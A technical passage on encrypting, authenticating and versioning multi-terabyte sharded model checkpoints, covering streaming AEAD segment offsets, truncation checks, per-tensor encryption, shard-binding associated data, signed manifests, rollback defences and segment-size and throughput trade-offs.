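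| | First byte of the tensor | Last byte of the tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext offset x | 3,221,225,472 | 3,326,083,071 |
| x + 24 | 3,221,225,496 | 3,326,083,095 |
| Segment (quotient after dividing by 1,048,560) | 3,072 | 3,172 |
| Position in the segment (remainder) | 49,176 | 50,775 |

The loader needs the 101 segments from 3,072 to 3,172. They occupy bytes 3,221,225,472 to 3,327,131,647 of the encrypted file, so the loader can fetch them with one ranged request for 101 MiB. Exactly 1 MiB of that is not tensor data: 49,176 bytes of other weights before the tensor, 997,784 bytes after it, and 1,616 bytes of tags.

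Apart from tags, a read fetches less than two segments of unneeded data, however long the tensor is. This overhead is proportionally larger for short tensors. A vector of 8,192 16-bit weights takes up 16 KiB, but reading it alone requires fetching at least 1 MiB. Loaders should therefore combine neighbouring tensors into one request. Amazon's object store, S3, accepts only one range per request, according to AWS, so ten scattered tensors take ten requests.

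Reading a slice of a tensor can also require decrypting much more data than the slice contains. Suppose eight GPUs split a matrix of shape [8192, 8192] by columns. Each GPU needs 2 KiB from every 16 KiB row, and a 1 MiB segment covers 64 rows, so every segment contains part of every GPU's slice. Each loader therefore has to decrypt all 128 MiB of the matrix to keep 16 MiB. The example in Hugging Face's documentation also slices by columns. On a machine with eight GPUs, it is better for one process to decrypt the matrix and distribute the slices. Splitting by rows avoids the problem because each GPU's slice is then one continuous run of bytes.

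Google's C++ reader can be slow on object storage because it requests one segment at a time from the underlying source, so the 100 MiB tensor takes 101 requests in sequence. If each request takes 30 milliseconds to start, the tensor takes 3 seconds longer than necessary. A developer can avoid this by writing a source that fetches the full 101 MiB at once and serves the segments from memory. The reader also doesn't keep decrypted segments between calls, so a program that reads 64 small vectors from the same segment decrypts that segment 64 times.

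If a tag fails verification partway through a read, the C++ reader returns an error but leaves the segments it has already verified in the caller's buffer. Those bytes are genuine, but the tensor is incomplete, so the program must check the status before using the buffer.

### What a valid tag proves

If segment 3,072 passes its tag check, someone with the main key encrypted exactly these bytes as segment 3,072 of this file, under the shard name that the loader supplied. The check also establishes whether the segment is the last. Hoang and Shen (2020) and Fábrega and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for segments read in any order, so a partial read authenticates the bytes it covers as strongly as a full read would.

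A valid tag on one segment doesn't show that the other segments are intact. An attacker could have overwritten segment 3,000 with zeros or deleted everything after segment 3,173, and the loader would still read the tensor correctly. So a program can't conclude from checking a few segments that a backup is intact, or from loading one tensor that the next will load.

A valid tag also doesn't prove that the file is current, and partial reads make this worse. Suppose eight workers each open the same shard and read a different part. Each worker fetches the file's header from storage, so an attacker can send seven of them the current shard and the eighth a complete copy from last week. All the tags pass because each worker receives a consistent file, and the model then runs with a mixture of two checkpoints. STREAM and Tink would have prevented this mixture if a single reader had opened the file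 once.

To avoid mixing versions, one worker can read the 24-byte header and send it to the others over a connection the attacker doesn't control. The header contains the salt, so all eight workers derive the same file key and reject segments from any other version. They could still all get last week's file, which they can detect only with a trusted record of the current version, such as a manifest.

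Sullivan's July 2026 draft similarly distinguishes *per-segment authenticity* from *snapshot integrity*. Snapshot integrity means that a complete set of segments is the one the writer last recorded. In the SEAL construction, a reader checks this by combining the tags of all segments and comparing the result with a stored value. A reader who has read only one segment can't do this, and the draft forbids them from claiming snapshot integrity.

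The loader needs only the tags for this check, not the weights. A 5 GB shard in 1 MiB segments has 76 KB of tags, so a format that stored them together at the start would let the loader check the full set with one small request. Snapshots matter most for files that someone edits in place, because an attacker can restore an old version of a single segment.

### Finding the true end of the file

A program that reads a file from start to finish detects truncation at the end, because the last remaining segment isn't flagged as the last. One that skips between segments may never reach the end, so it can miss the truncation. Google's specification deliberately allows programs to read the start of a file without inspecting the end. A comment in Snowflake's Rust version of FLOE, by Jelić, warns that its random-access functions "do not directly protect you against truncation attacks". The comment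 is on the encryption side, where the caller decides which segment to mark as last, but it applies equally to reading.

To find the true length, the reader verifies the last segment first. For the 5 GB shard in Tink's format:

1. The storage reports a size of 5,000,076,328 bytes. The reader does not trust this figure yet.
2. Dividing by 1,048,576 and rounding up gives 4,769 segments, so the last one should be number 4,768. (If the division has no remainder, the last segment is full, not empty.)
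3. The reader fetches everything from byte 4,999,610,368 to the end, which is 465,960 bytes.
4. It decrypts them as segment 4,768 with the last-segment flag set to 1.
5. If the tag is valid, the plaintext length is 5,000,076,328 − 24 − 4,769 × 16 = 5,000,000,000 bytes.

An attacker can't make any other length pass verification, because the encrypter set the flag on only one segment and that segment's number is part of its nonce.

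Zoom's *Random-Access Decryption* describes the same approach for the company's own encrypted format. The reader first checks a commitment to the key. It then uses the file's apparent length on disk to calculate where the last chunk begins, and goes to that chunk before any other. The format has a 56-byte header followed by 16,400-byte chunks. The seek formula is simpler because the header is outside the chunks. If the tag takes 16 bytes of each chunk, offset x is in chunk floor(x / 16,384), which starts at byte 56 + 16,400 times the chunk number.

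The C++ reader in Google's Tink library doesn't check the last segment when it opens a file. It calculates the plaintext length from the file's reported size and uses that length to decide which segment should have the flag that marks the last one. If the file has been truncated, reads that stop before the truncation point therefore succeed, and a read that reaches it fails. In Java, a program can check for truncation by seeking to the position that `size()` returns and trying to read a byte, because Tink authenticates the end-of-file result.

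Safetensors files offer a second way to find the length. The format requires the last tensor to end where the file ends, so once the loader has verified the segments that contain the Safetensors header, it can calculate the correct length and compare it with the reported size. Checking the last segment then only confirms that this segment is present and intact. Other containers don't allow this. PyTorch's checkpoint format, for example, is a ZIP archive with its directory at the end, so a reader must find the true end before it can locate any tensor.

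Fetching the first and last segment of each of the 400 shards transfers at most 800 MiB, or 0.04% of the checkpoint, and the loader can request both segments at the same time. Sullivan's draft allows a program to use segments before it has checked the last one, but requires it to treat them as "unverified with respect to completeness".

### Random access to a file encrypted in one call

A 5 GB shard fits in a single AES-GCM call. Counter mode can start at any block, so the loader can decrypt one tensor without reading the rest of the shard, although verifying the authentication tag requires the whole ciphertext. The byte at plaintext offset x is in the block with counter value floor(x / 16) + 2, so the tensor at 3 GiB starts at counter value 201,326,594. The loader fetches exactly 100 MiB, generates the matching keystream and XORs the two.

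But the loader can't check the tag without the other 4.9 GB of the shard, so it gets no protection against tampering.

Amazon's S3 Encryption Client is a library that encrypts files on the user's machine before uploading them to S3. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts*, each stored file, or object, gets its own 256-bit key and a 16-byte AES-GCM tag. Large files are uploaded in parts, but the parts form a single encrypted message. A program that uploads the parts itself must mark the last one so that the client can finish the encryption.

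AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Java examples* states that ranged reads are not authenticated. The client decrypts the requested range in counter mode. In version 3 and later, the developer must enable this with the `enableLegacyUnauthenticatedModes` setting. When AWS first added AES-GCM to an older client, it promised that ranged reads would work the same way in every encryption mode.

Version 4 adds key commitment by default. This lets the client confirm that it has the right key for a ranged read, but does not verify that the bytes are genuine.

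Besides permitting ranged reads, the setting may let the client accept objects encrypted in CBC, an older mode without tags, unless the developer has also chosen the strictest commitment policy. AWS's *Supported encryption algorithms* describes the setting as a temporary fix, to be removed once old objects have been re-encrypted, but a weight loader that depends on ranged reads would always need it.

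The client returns the entire object, for example 5 GB instead of the expected 100 MiB, if the range is written as `10-20` instead of `bytes=10-20` or if its start comes after its end.

Full reads are safe by default but awkward for large files. The Java client holds the whole object in memory until it has verified the tag, and it rejects objects above 64 MB unless the developer raises the limit, which can go up to 64 GB. The Go client has a fixed limit of 63 GiB. A 5 GB shard is 78 times the Java default, and the error message directs the developer to *delayed authentication*, a mode that releases plaintext before checking the tag. Raising the buffer limit is safer. AWS recommends the buffered mode whenever possible and warns that a program using delayed authentication must read to the end before it relies on any of the data.

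The 2 TB archive is too large for this client in any mode, because one AES-GCM call can't encrypt that much data. A developer who wants verified partial reads from S3 can encrypt the file with Tink or FLOE first and upload the result as an ordinary object. The normal S3 client then fetches ranges of ciphertext, and the loader decrypts and verifies them.

### Encrypting tensor by tensor

Because loaders read weights by tensor, a developer might encrypt each tensor in its own AEAD call instead of splitting the file at fixed intervals. *CryptoTensors*, a December 2025 paper from Huawei and two Chinese universities, extends the Safetensors format to do this. Each tensor gets a random key and a random nonce. A master key encrypts the tensor keys, and the header's metadata section stores the encrypted keys, nonces and tags. Each encrypted tensor keeps the original's length and position, so the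 offsets remain correct.

An ordinary Safetensors program can therefore open the file and list the tensors, but it gets ciphertext when it reads one. The names and shapes are visible to everyone. The extra metadata is about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors.

The current CryptoTensors library has two versions of the format. Version 1 encrypts each tensor in one piece, as in the paper, while version 2 cuts it into chunks of 2 MiB. (One line of the documentation says that the library encrypts the entire header. The format description on the same page shows a readable one, as the paper does.)

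The table compares what a loader has to fetch for the 100 MiB tensor, leaving aside the file's header:

| How the 5 GB shard is encrypted | To read the whole tensor | To read its first 1 MiB | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AES-GCM call, counter mode only | 100 MiB | 1 MiB | No |
| One AES-GCM call, with the tag check | 5 GB | 5 GB | Yes |
| Tink with 1 MiB segments | 101 MiB | 2 MiB | Yes |
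| One call per tensor | 100 MiB | 100 MiB | Yes |
| Each tensor in 2 MiB chunks | 100 MiB | 2 MiB | Yes |

Encrypting whole tensors saves 1 MiB in this example but is much worse for reading slices. If eight GPUs each need an eighth of the rows, each loader has to fetch and decrypt the full tensor to verify its share. Version 2 should solve this, but it brings back the risks of naive segmentation inside each tensor, so anyone adopting it should test that the library rejects chunks in the wrong order.

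### Can an attacker exchange two tensors?

*CryptoTensors* mentions no associated data for the tensors, but the format still stops an attacker from swapping two of the same size. If the attacker exchanges only the ciphertexts, the loader decrypts each with the other's key and both tags fail. To make the tags pass, the attacker would also have to exchange the two entries in the header, which would invalidate the header's Ed25519 digital signature. The signature also protects the offsets, so the loader will notice if someone truncates the file.

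The protection depends on where the loader gets the key for checking the signature. In the paper's design, the header can include a pointer to that key, such as a web address. If a loader follows the pointer without checking it, an attacker can swap the entries, sign the new header with their own key and point the loader to that key. The tensor keys still decrypt under the genuine master key, so the swap succeeds. The loader therefore has to accept only signing keys that it already trusts, or certificates that lead back to a trusted authority. Adding the model's identity and the tensor's name as associated data would provide a second defence with little overhead, because tag verification would then fail even if the signature check missed the swap.

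The signature doesn't cover the tensor data. For encrypted tensors, the signed tags mostly make up for this. But the format lets a developer leave some tensors unencrypted to save time, and the paper describes no tag or hash for those, so an attacker could apparently change them without invalidating the signature. A developer who encrypts only the fine-tuned layers of a public model, as the paper suggests, would leave the other layers open to tampering.

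People who legitimately hold the key can also get around the signature. They know the GHASH key H, so they can replace a tensor with weights of their choice and solve for one 16-byte block that makes the old tag valid again. That block decrypts to eight random 16-bit weights, and a few hundred attempts should produce eight harmless ones. The header is unchanged, so the developer's signature still passes. The threat model used so far gives attackers no keys, but *CryptoTensors* is meant for distributing models to customers, and one customer could pass an altered copy to another who holds the same key. A SHA-256 hash of each tensor in the signed header would prevent this.

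### What decryption costs a memory-mapped loader

Safetensors loads quickly partly because of memory mapping. A tensor is a pointer into the mapped file, and several processes on one machine can share the same copy. With an encrypted file, the mapped pages contain ciphertext, so the loader has to decrypt a tensor into separate memory before the program can use it. If memory runs short, the system can't drop the plaintext pages and read them again from the file.

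*CryptoTensors* measured this overhead on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The test machine had 512 GB of memory and an ordinary hard disk, and each result is the mean of 20 runs. The tests compared the original Safetensors library with CryptoTensors on unencrypted files and on files fully encrypted with AES-256-GCM. To ensure the data reached memory, the test program summed the values of every tensor.

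Unencrypted files loaded about as fast as before. With encryption, reading every tensor took 2.3 times as long on average in NumPy and 59 times as long in PyTorch. For the largest model, the PyTorch time rose from 1.6 to 95 seconds. No hard disk can read a file of over 60 GB in 1.6 seconds, so the file must already have been in the operating system's memory cache. The slowdown would be smaller if the file had to be read from storage.

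Most of the extra time had little to do with cryptography. For a tensor of about 300 MiB, loading took 0.41 seconds in PyTorch:

| Step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted data | 0.185 | 45% |
| Decrypting it | 0.055 | 14% |
| Turning the result into a Python object | 0.168 | 41% |

The copies also used memory. At its peak, the program needed nearly 900 MiB for that one tensor.

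In vLLM, loading the largest model took 112 seconds instead of 7.6. The paper reports an average slowdown in vLLM of about 8 times, but its measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average 13. Once a model had loaded, it generated text at practically the same speed as before.

These figures are for an early prototype, and the CryptoTensors library has since removed one of the copies. On Python 3.11 and later, frameworks can use the decrypted data in place. The library calls this zero-copy, but the term applies only after decryption.

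Losing memory mapping need not matter much when weights are loaded onto a GPU. The data has to move from main memory to the GPU anyway, and a well-written loader can decrypt each segment straight into the buffer from which the GPU copies it. It matters more when a model runs on the CPU and uses the mapped file as its working memory. An encrypting file system such as gocryptfs can preserve memory mapping in that case, because the operating system caches the decrypted pages. However, gocryptfs doesn't detect truncation at a block boundary.

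## Binding the shards into one checkpoint

Streaming AEAD protects one file at a time, but the sharded checkpoint has 401 files: 400 shards and an index that maps each tensor to its shard. Suppose the developer encrypts every shard correctly with Tink or FLOE under one main key, but leaves the associated data empty and the index unencrypted. An attacker who controls the storage can then change the set without touching the inside of any file:

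- They can delete a shard. A loader that reads whatever files it finds builds a model with missing tensors, and some loaders fill such gaps with random values and only print a warning.
- They can exchange two shards by renaming them. With Safetensors files this usually causes an error, because the tensor names move with the data. But training jobs often save one file per GPU, each with the same tensor names and a different slice of every matrix. Exchanging two of those puts the slices in the wrong order, and the checkpoint loads normally.
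- They can mix training steps by replacing shard 7 of step 12,000 with shard 7 of step 11,000. Names and shapes match, so nothing fails.
- They can edit the index, either dropping tensors from it or pointing an entry at a file from another checkpoint.
- They can restore a complete older checkpoint, index included.

### Associated data for a shard

Associated data can tie each shard to its place in the set and to the set's version. Four fields and a fixed label are enough:

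| Field | Bytes | Value for shard 7 at step 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for this format | 8 | `434b505441414431` ("CKPTAAD1") |
| Checkpoint identifier | 16 | `8c1f47a2d05be96633f01ab7c4925e0d` |
| Training step | 8 | `0000000000002ee0` |
| Shard number, counting from 0 | 4 | `00000007` |
| Shard count | 4 | `00000190` |

The numbers are big-endian, and the whole string is 40 bytes long. Fixed widths matter because two different shards must never produce the same string. If a program simply joins decimal numbers, step 1200 and shard 17 give `120017`, and so do step 12001 and shard 7. A field of variable length, such as a model name, needs its length written in front of it.

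The training job generates the identifier at random each time it saves a checkpoint. The step number alone doesn't identify a checkpoint, because a job that crashes after step 12,000 and resumes from step 11,000 will reach step 12,000 again, probably with slightly different weights.

The loader builds the 40 bytes for the shard it wants and supplies them for decryption. In the table below, A, B and C stand for the identifiers of three checkpoints:

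| Attack | Used for encryption | Supplied by the loader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 9 in place of shard 7 | A, 12000, 9, 400 | A, 12000, 7, 400 | Fails |
| Shard 7 from an older step | B, 11000, 7, 400 | A, 12000, 7, 400 | Fails |
| Shard 7 from the run before the crash | C, 12000, 7, 400 | A, 12000, 7, 400 | Fails |
| Last 10 shards deleted, count given as 390 | A, 12000, 0, 400 | A, 12000, 0, 390 | Fails |
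| Complete older checkpoint, with its identifier | B, 11000, 0, 400 | B, 11000, 0, 400 | Passes |

The loader has to fix the identifier, step and count once and use them for every shard. If it looks them up separately for each file, an attacker can supply a different checkpoint's values each time. The loader also has to check that every shard number from 0 to 399 is present, since a missing file has no tag to verify and so can't cause an authentication failure.

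The index also needs protection. If the loader takes the associated data from the index, an attacker who can edit the index can point an entry at an old shard and include the associated data that matches it, and the old shard will decrypt without an error. The developer can encrypt the index as one more member of the set, with a number that no shard uses, such as `ffffffff`.

### Why separate keys don't fix the order

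If each shard has its own random key, whether the associated data is still needed depends on where the keys are stored. In a common design, a main key encrypts ("wraps") each shard's key, and the software stores the wrapped key in the shard's header. If an attacker swaps the files for shards 7 and 9, each wrapped key moves with its shard. The loader then opens the file named `shard-0007`, unwraps the key for shard 9, and decrypts shard 9 without an error, because every tag is valid.

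The age format works this way and has no associated data, so an attacker can freely swap shards that a developer encrypted to the same recipient.

The 400 keys fix the shard order if the loader gets them from a trusted table that lists them by shard number. Otherwise, the software can authenticate the 40 bytes when it wraps the key, or derive the key from those bytes as Tink and FLOE do.

### A manifest of the whole set

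A manifest lists every file in the checkpoint, with each file's length and digest (a cryptographic hash, usually SHA-256). The loader first authenticates the manifest, then accepts only the files on it. This covers the index and any configuration files as well as the shards, and stops an attacker from adding a file.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed manifest over separate signatures for each file, partly because users would otherwise have to fetch and check many signatures. Separate signatures also can't prevent someone from mixing shards from two different releases, since each shard's signature would still be valid.

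Listing each file's length in the manifest lets a loader reject a file of the wrong size before reading 5 GB, even though the SHA-256 digest would also catch the mismatch. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool for checking model files before loading them, checks the length first. It can also authenticate the manifest with HMAC under a shared key. Because the same JSON data can be written in several ways, it sorts the JSON keys and fixes the separators before computing the HMAC. Once an operator has configured trusted keys, it rejects unsigned manifests, since an attacker could otherwise replace the manifest and leave out the authentication code.

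### Flat lists and hash trees

With one digest per shard, the manifest is small, but a loader has to hash an entire 5 GB shard to check a single tensor. The manifest could instead list a digest for every 1 MiB segment. The checkpoint has 1.9 million segments, so the list would take up 61 MB, and a loader would have to fetch the whole list to authenticate it.

A hash tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each segment, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. For four segments with digests h₀ to h₃,

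root = H(H(h₀ ‖ h₁) ‖ H(h₂ ‖ h₃))

A reader who has segment 2 computes h₂. It needs only h₃ and H(h₀ ‖ h₁) to recompute the root, and can fetch both from untrusted storage, because a false value would give the wrong root. A 5 GB shard has 4,769 segments and therefore 13 levels, so the proof for one segment is 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. (The hash must also distinguish segments from inner nodes, and the manifest must give the true length, or an attacker can present a branch as the whole tree, as with pCloud.)

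| What the manifest lists | Digests or headers in total | Needed to check one segment |
|---|---|---|
| A digest of each shard | 12.8 KB | The rest of the shard |
| A digest of each segment | 61 MB | Nothing more |
| The root of a tree for each shard | 12.8 KB | 416 bytes |
| The 24-byte Tink header of each shard | 9.6 KB | The main key |

The option in the last row takes the least computation for a lab that encrypts its own weights, because it doesn't require hashing them. Each file has its own random header, and someone without the main key can't make a second valid file with the same header. An authenticated list of headers therefore fixes the version of every shard, and the ordinary segment tags authenticate each shard's contents.

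This works only if everyone who holds the main key is honest, since any of them could encrypt different weights under an old header. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system for protected virtual machines that builds the tree from the segments' authentication tags instead of hashing the data separately. This shortcut has the same limitation. Someone who knows an AES-GCM key can make different data with the same tag, so a tree of GCM tags stops outsiders but not key holders.

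### Signatures and the OpenSSF format

HMAC has the same weakness as shared encryption keys, because any machine that can check a manifest can also forge one. With a digital signature, the training job holds a private key and the inference servers hold only the public key. A compromised server can still leak the weights, but it can't produce a manifest that other servers accept. The signature also shows who produced the files. The training job still needs a list or a tree, because it signs either the list or the tree's root.

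The main current standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers a model's weights, configuration and tokenizer together. The signature file contains a flat list of file paths and digests, using in-toto, a general format for statements about software. A signed envelope surrounds the list, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or other material for checking the signature. To verify a model, the software checks the signature, rehashes the files and compares the results with the list.

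Version 1.0 of the reference library came out in April 2025. The latest version appears to be Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October, which Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation still described in June 2026. Sigstore labels the package alpha software, but companies already rely on the format. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models use version 1.1.1.

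The library can hash whole files or 1 GB pieces. Hashing in pieces is faster because several processor cores can work at once. The library doesn't build a hash tree. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* page, hashing single tensors is a possible future addition. So OMS suits a server that loads entire shards better than one that reads a few tensors.

Signers can use their own key, a certificate, a hardware device, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which ties a short-lived certificate to an identity such as an email address and records the signing in a transparency log. A lab with secret checkpoints would probably prefer its own key or a private Sigstore installation, because anyone can find signing events in the public log.

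The library lets a signer exclude files, and excluded files have no protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and metadata while leaving the signed weights intact. Signing the entire bundle prevents it. For a sharded checkpoint, the index is the most important file to include. The OMS list has no field for a training step or checkpoint identifier, but the developer can write both into a small file in the same folder, and the library will hash that file with the rest.

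A valid signature shows only that the signer approved the exact bytes it covers. It doesn't show that a compressed copy of a model comes from the signed original. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models, whose weights have fewer bits than the originals. None recorded enough about the process for someone else to reproduce the files from that record alone. A lab that quantizes its weights before serving them should therefore sign a new manifest for the quantized files.

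### Plaintext or ciphertext?

A digest of the ciphertext lets anyone, even a backup service that should never see the weights, check a shard without a key, and it reveals nothing about the weights. However, re-encrypting a shard under a new key changes the digest, so the lab has to sign a new manifest. The digest also doesn't guarantee which weights the shard decrypts to, because AES-GCM lacks key commitment.

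A digest of the plaintext identifies the weights themselves, so it stays the same when the lab re-encrypts them. But only key holders can check it, and the lab also has to encrypt the manifest so that outsiders can't compare its digests with those of public shards. The manifest is small enough to encrypt in a single AES-GCM call.

For a lab's own storage, ciphertext digests seem the better default. Plaintext digests make more sense when the signature has to accompany a model from one organisation to another.

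Either choice requires hashing 2 TB. On the machine that Sommer and colleagues tested, one core computed SHA-256 at about 1 GB per second and AES-256-GCM at over 4 GB per second, so hashing takes about four times as long as decryption. Hashing the whole checkpoint would take about 33 minutes on one core, though the loader can hash many shards in parallel.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. Hashing during the download may add more than 0.1% on fast networks. In the study, a 140 GB model took 40.7 minutes to download from object storage, or about 57 MB per second. A single core can hash far faster than that, but it could not keep up with a download of several gigabytes per second.

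Hashing on the GPU is another option. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models after they reach GPU memory and reports speeds up to 269 times those of a CPU-based baseline. Because the GPU holds decrypted weights, this method works only with digests of the plaintext.

### Restoring a complete older checkpoint

Suppose a server loads the step-11,000 checkpoint on Monday, when it is the newest. By Friday the lab has published step 12,000, but the attacker serves Monday's files again, with their index, manifest and signature. The server receives the same bytes it correctly accepted on Monday, so any check that uses only those bytes will accept them again.

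A version number, hash or signature stored in the files can't reveal that an attacker has restored an old checkpoint, because the attacker restores the old field along with everything else. Sommer and colleagues note that old weights can bring back known vulnerabilities such as backdoors. An older checkpoint may also predate safety training. To detect the substitution, the server needs a record of the current version stored where the attacker can't change it.

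The simplest source is the server's own configuration, where an operator deploying a checkpoint can put the 32-byte digest of its manifest. The loader then rejects any other manifest. Kliukovkin has proposed this for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, where it would catch outdated files as well as altered ones. It suits inference servers because their operators choose each new version deliberately.

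A training job that resumes automatically needs a source that software can update, such as a monotonic counter, which can only go up. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a basic check in which the program stores a version number in its encrypted data and refuses to start unless that number equals the counter. The job should write and verify the new checkpoint before raising the counter, so that a crash in between leaves the previous checkpoint valid. If the job raises the counter first and crashes before it finishes writing, no checkpoint matches the counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that the program can't tell this from an attack.

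Hardware counters are slow and wear out. Sommer and colleagues cite 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and a lifetime of days under heavy use. Neither problem matters much for a job that saves every hour, because it needs only 8,760 updates a year. The bigger problem is that a hardware counter belongs to one machine, while hundreds of servers may need its value. Those servers need a trusted network service, which can store the manifest's digest next to the number. The digest rules out a second manifest with the same number, perhaps left over from a failed save.

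The version number should count publications, not training steps. Researchers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose, such as when training becomes unstable. If the version were the step number, going back from 12,000 to 11,000 would look like an attack. With a publication number, the lab signs a new manifest that lists the old shards under the next number, without re-encrypting anything.

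An append-only log can also serve as the trusted source, but only if the reader finds the newest entry for the model in a copy of the log known to be recent. Sigstore's log supplies a proof that it contains a given signature, but that proof is not enough, because an old checkpoint's signature is also in the log and has an equally valid proof.

Where servers can't contact such a service at every start, the lab can limit how old a restored checkpoint may be. In *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications* (2020), the file owner's software regularly adds a new timestamp to the root of a hash tree and signs the root again. If a lab signs its manifest every day and servers reject signatures older than 24 hours, an attacker can bring back a replaced checkpoint for a day at most. Servers need a clock that the attacker can't set back, and the signing key has to stay online.

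## Setting the parameters and testing the result

For the 2 TB checkpoint, the remaining decisions are the segment size, the number of keys and the format.

### Segment size

| | 4 KiB | 64 KiB | 1 MiB | 16 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in 2 TB | 488 million | 30.5 million | 1.9 million | 119,210 |
| Size of all tags | 7.8 GB | 488 MB | 31 MB | 1.9 MB |
| Least memory per reader | 4 KiB | 64 KiB | 1 MiB | 16 MiB |
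| Average fetch for a 16 KiB vector | 20 KiB | 80 KiB | 1.02 MiB | 16.02 MiB |
| Average fetch for a 10 MiB tensor | 10.004 MiB | 10.06 MiB | 11 MiB | 26 MiB |

The sizes count only plaintext. FLOE stores 32 bytes per segment instead of 16, which doubles the second row.

A read that starts at a random position fetches, on average, one segment of unneeded data. This matters most for models with many medium-sized tensors. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, each with its own tensors. *FlashBoot* gives their size as roughly 1 to 50 MB each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has tens of thousands of them. With 16 MiB segments, a loader that picks out single 10 MiB tensors would fetch 2.6 times as much data as it needs. With 1 MiB segments, it would fetch 1.1 times as much.

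Segments smaller than 1 MiB save little time on object storage. If a request takes 30 milliseconds to start and then delivers 1 GB per second, reading an extra 1 MiB adds only about 1 millisecond. Smaller segments make more sense for scattered reads from a fast local disk.

Small segments also take more processor time, because every AES-GCM call has some fixed overhead. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* describes a faster implementation for Google's fork of OpenSSL. On AMD's Genoa server processors, it decrypted 4 KiB messages at 8.9 GB/s and 16 KiB messages at 10.1 GB/s. The difference between these speeds implies an overhead of about 70 nanoseconds per call, which is 16% of the time needed for a 4 KiB segment, about 1% for 64 KiB, and less than 0.1% for 1 MiB.

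1 MiB is therefore a good default for checkpoints, and 64 KiB is reasonable if the loader often reads small pieces. The main reason to choose 4 KiB is that the device has very little memory.

### The security budget

The archive has 1.25 × 10^11 AES blocks, or about 2^36.9. If one key encrypts all of it, the single-key bound on an attacker's advantage is

(2^36.9)^2 / 2^129 ≈ 2^-55

If each of the 400 shards has its own key, the multi-key bound applies. There are 2^20.9 segments of 2^16 blocks each, and each key encrypts 2^28.2 blocks:

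2^20.9 × 2^16 × 2^28.2 / 2^127 ≈ 2^-62

Separate keys make the bound about 100 times smaller. Segment size hardly affects either result, because both depend on the total amount of data.

The difference grows when a training job saves a checkpoint every hour for a year:

| Keys | One checkpoint | 8,760 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | 2^-55 | 2^-29 |
| A new key for each 2 TB archive | 2^-55 | 2^-40 |
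| A new key for each 5 GB shard | 2^-62 | 2^-49 |

These figures assume 256-bit keys. As Günther and colleagues point out, no bound of this kind can be lower than the attacker's chance of guessing the key. With a 128-bit key, 2^80 guesses succeed with probability 2^-48, which is higher than either result for a single checkpoint.

If the software uses random 96-bit nonces under one long-lived key, NIST's cap of 2^32 calls also applies. With 1 MiB segments, the cap allows about 2,250 checkpoints, so a job that saves every hour would need a new key after 94 days. With 64 KiB segments it allows 140 checkpoints, and with 4 KiB segments the job would reach it during the ninth checkpoint. Failed and repeated saves count too, since their calls also used nonces.

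### Is decryption the bottleneck?

Decryption usually doesn't limit loading speed if the loader uses several processor cores. The table shows how fast BoringSSL decrypts 16 KiB messages with AES-256-GCM, apparently on one core.

| Processor | Old code (GB/s) | New code (GB/s) | 2 TB with the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Genoa | 4.2 | 10.1 | 3.3 minutes |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 4.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 minutes |
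| Intel Emerald Rapids | 5.3 | 14.2 | 2.3 minutes |
| AMD Zen 5 (desktop) | 7.1 | 27.2 | 1.2 minutes |

The new code is 2.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the old, so the choice of library can matter more than the choice of server. Older processors also gain. BoringSSL's *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM* reports an 80 to 85% improvement on Milan, AMD's previous server generation, which previously reached about 4 GB/s.

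Storage speeds vary far more:

- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured reads with empty caches at 34.7 MB/s from a shared network file system and 130 MB/s from local block storage. At those speeds, 2 TB would take 16 hours or 4.3 hours.
- In *FlashBoot*'s tests, two existing loaders needed 73 and 117 seconds to load an 805 GB checkpoint from disk on one server. That is 7 to 11 GB/s, or 3 to 5 minutes for 2 TB.
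- MLPerf Storage is an industry benchmark that imitates the storage traffic of AI jobs. A sample run in LLNL's *MLPerf Storage* instructions, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, loaded a checkpoint at 10.6 GiB/s for eight simulated accelerators.
- Among the 2026 results in StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*, a system from TuringData delivered 539.9 GiB/s to eight client machines, or about 72 GB/s each.

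One core is more than enough for the first case and roughly keeps pace in the second and third. TuringData's system would need about eight Genoa cores per client if speed scales in proportion to core count, and server processors have dozens of cores. The loader can also decrypt one segment while it fetches the next, so the total time is close to that of the slower step.

When a small model loads from a fast disk, loading the weights takes up little of the startup time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed how long vLLM takes to start a model on a new server. A model with 7 billion parameters took 74.3 seconds, including 6.9 seconds to load the weights and 24.4 seconds for compilation. Decrypting the roughly 15 GB of weights on one Genoa core would add at most 1.5 seconds. Loading takes a larger share of the time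 for bigger models and on slower storage, but then the loader mostly waits for data, and decryption can run during the wait.

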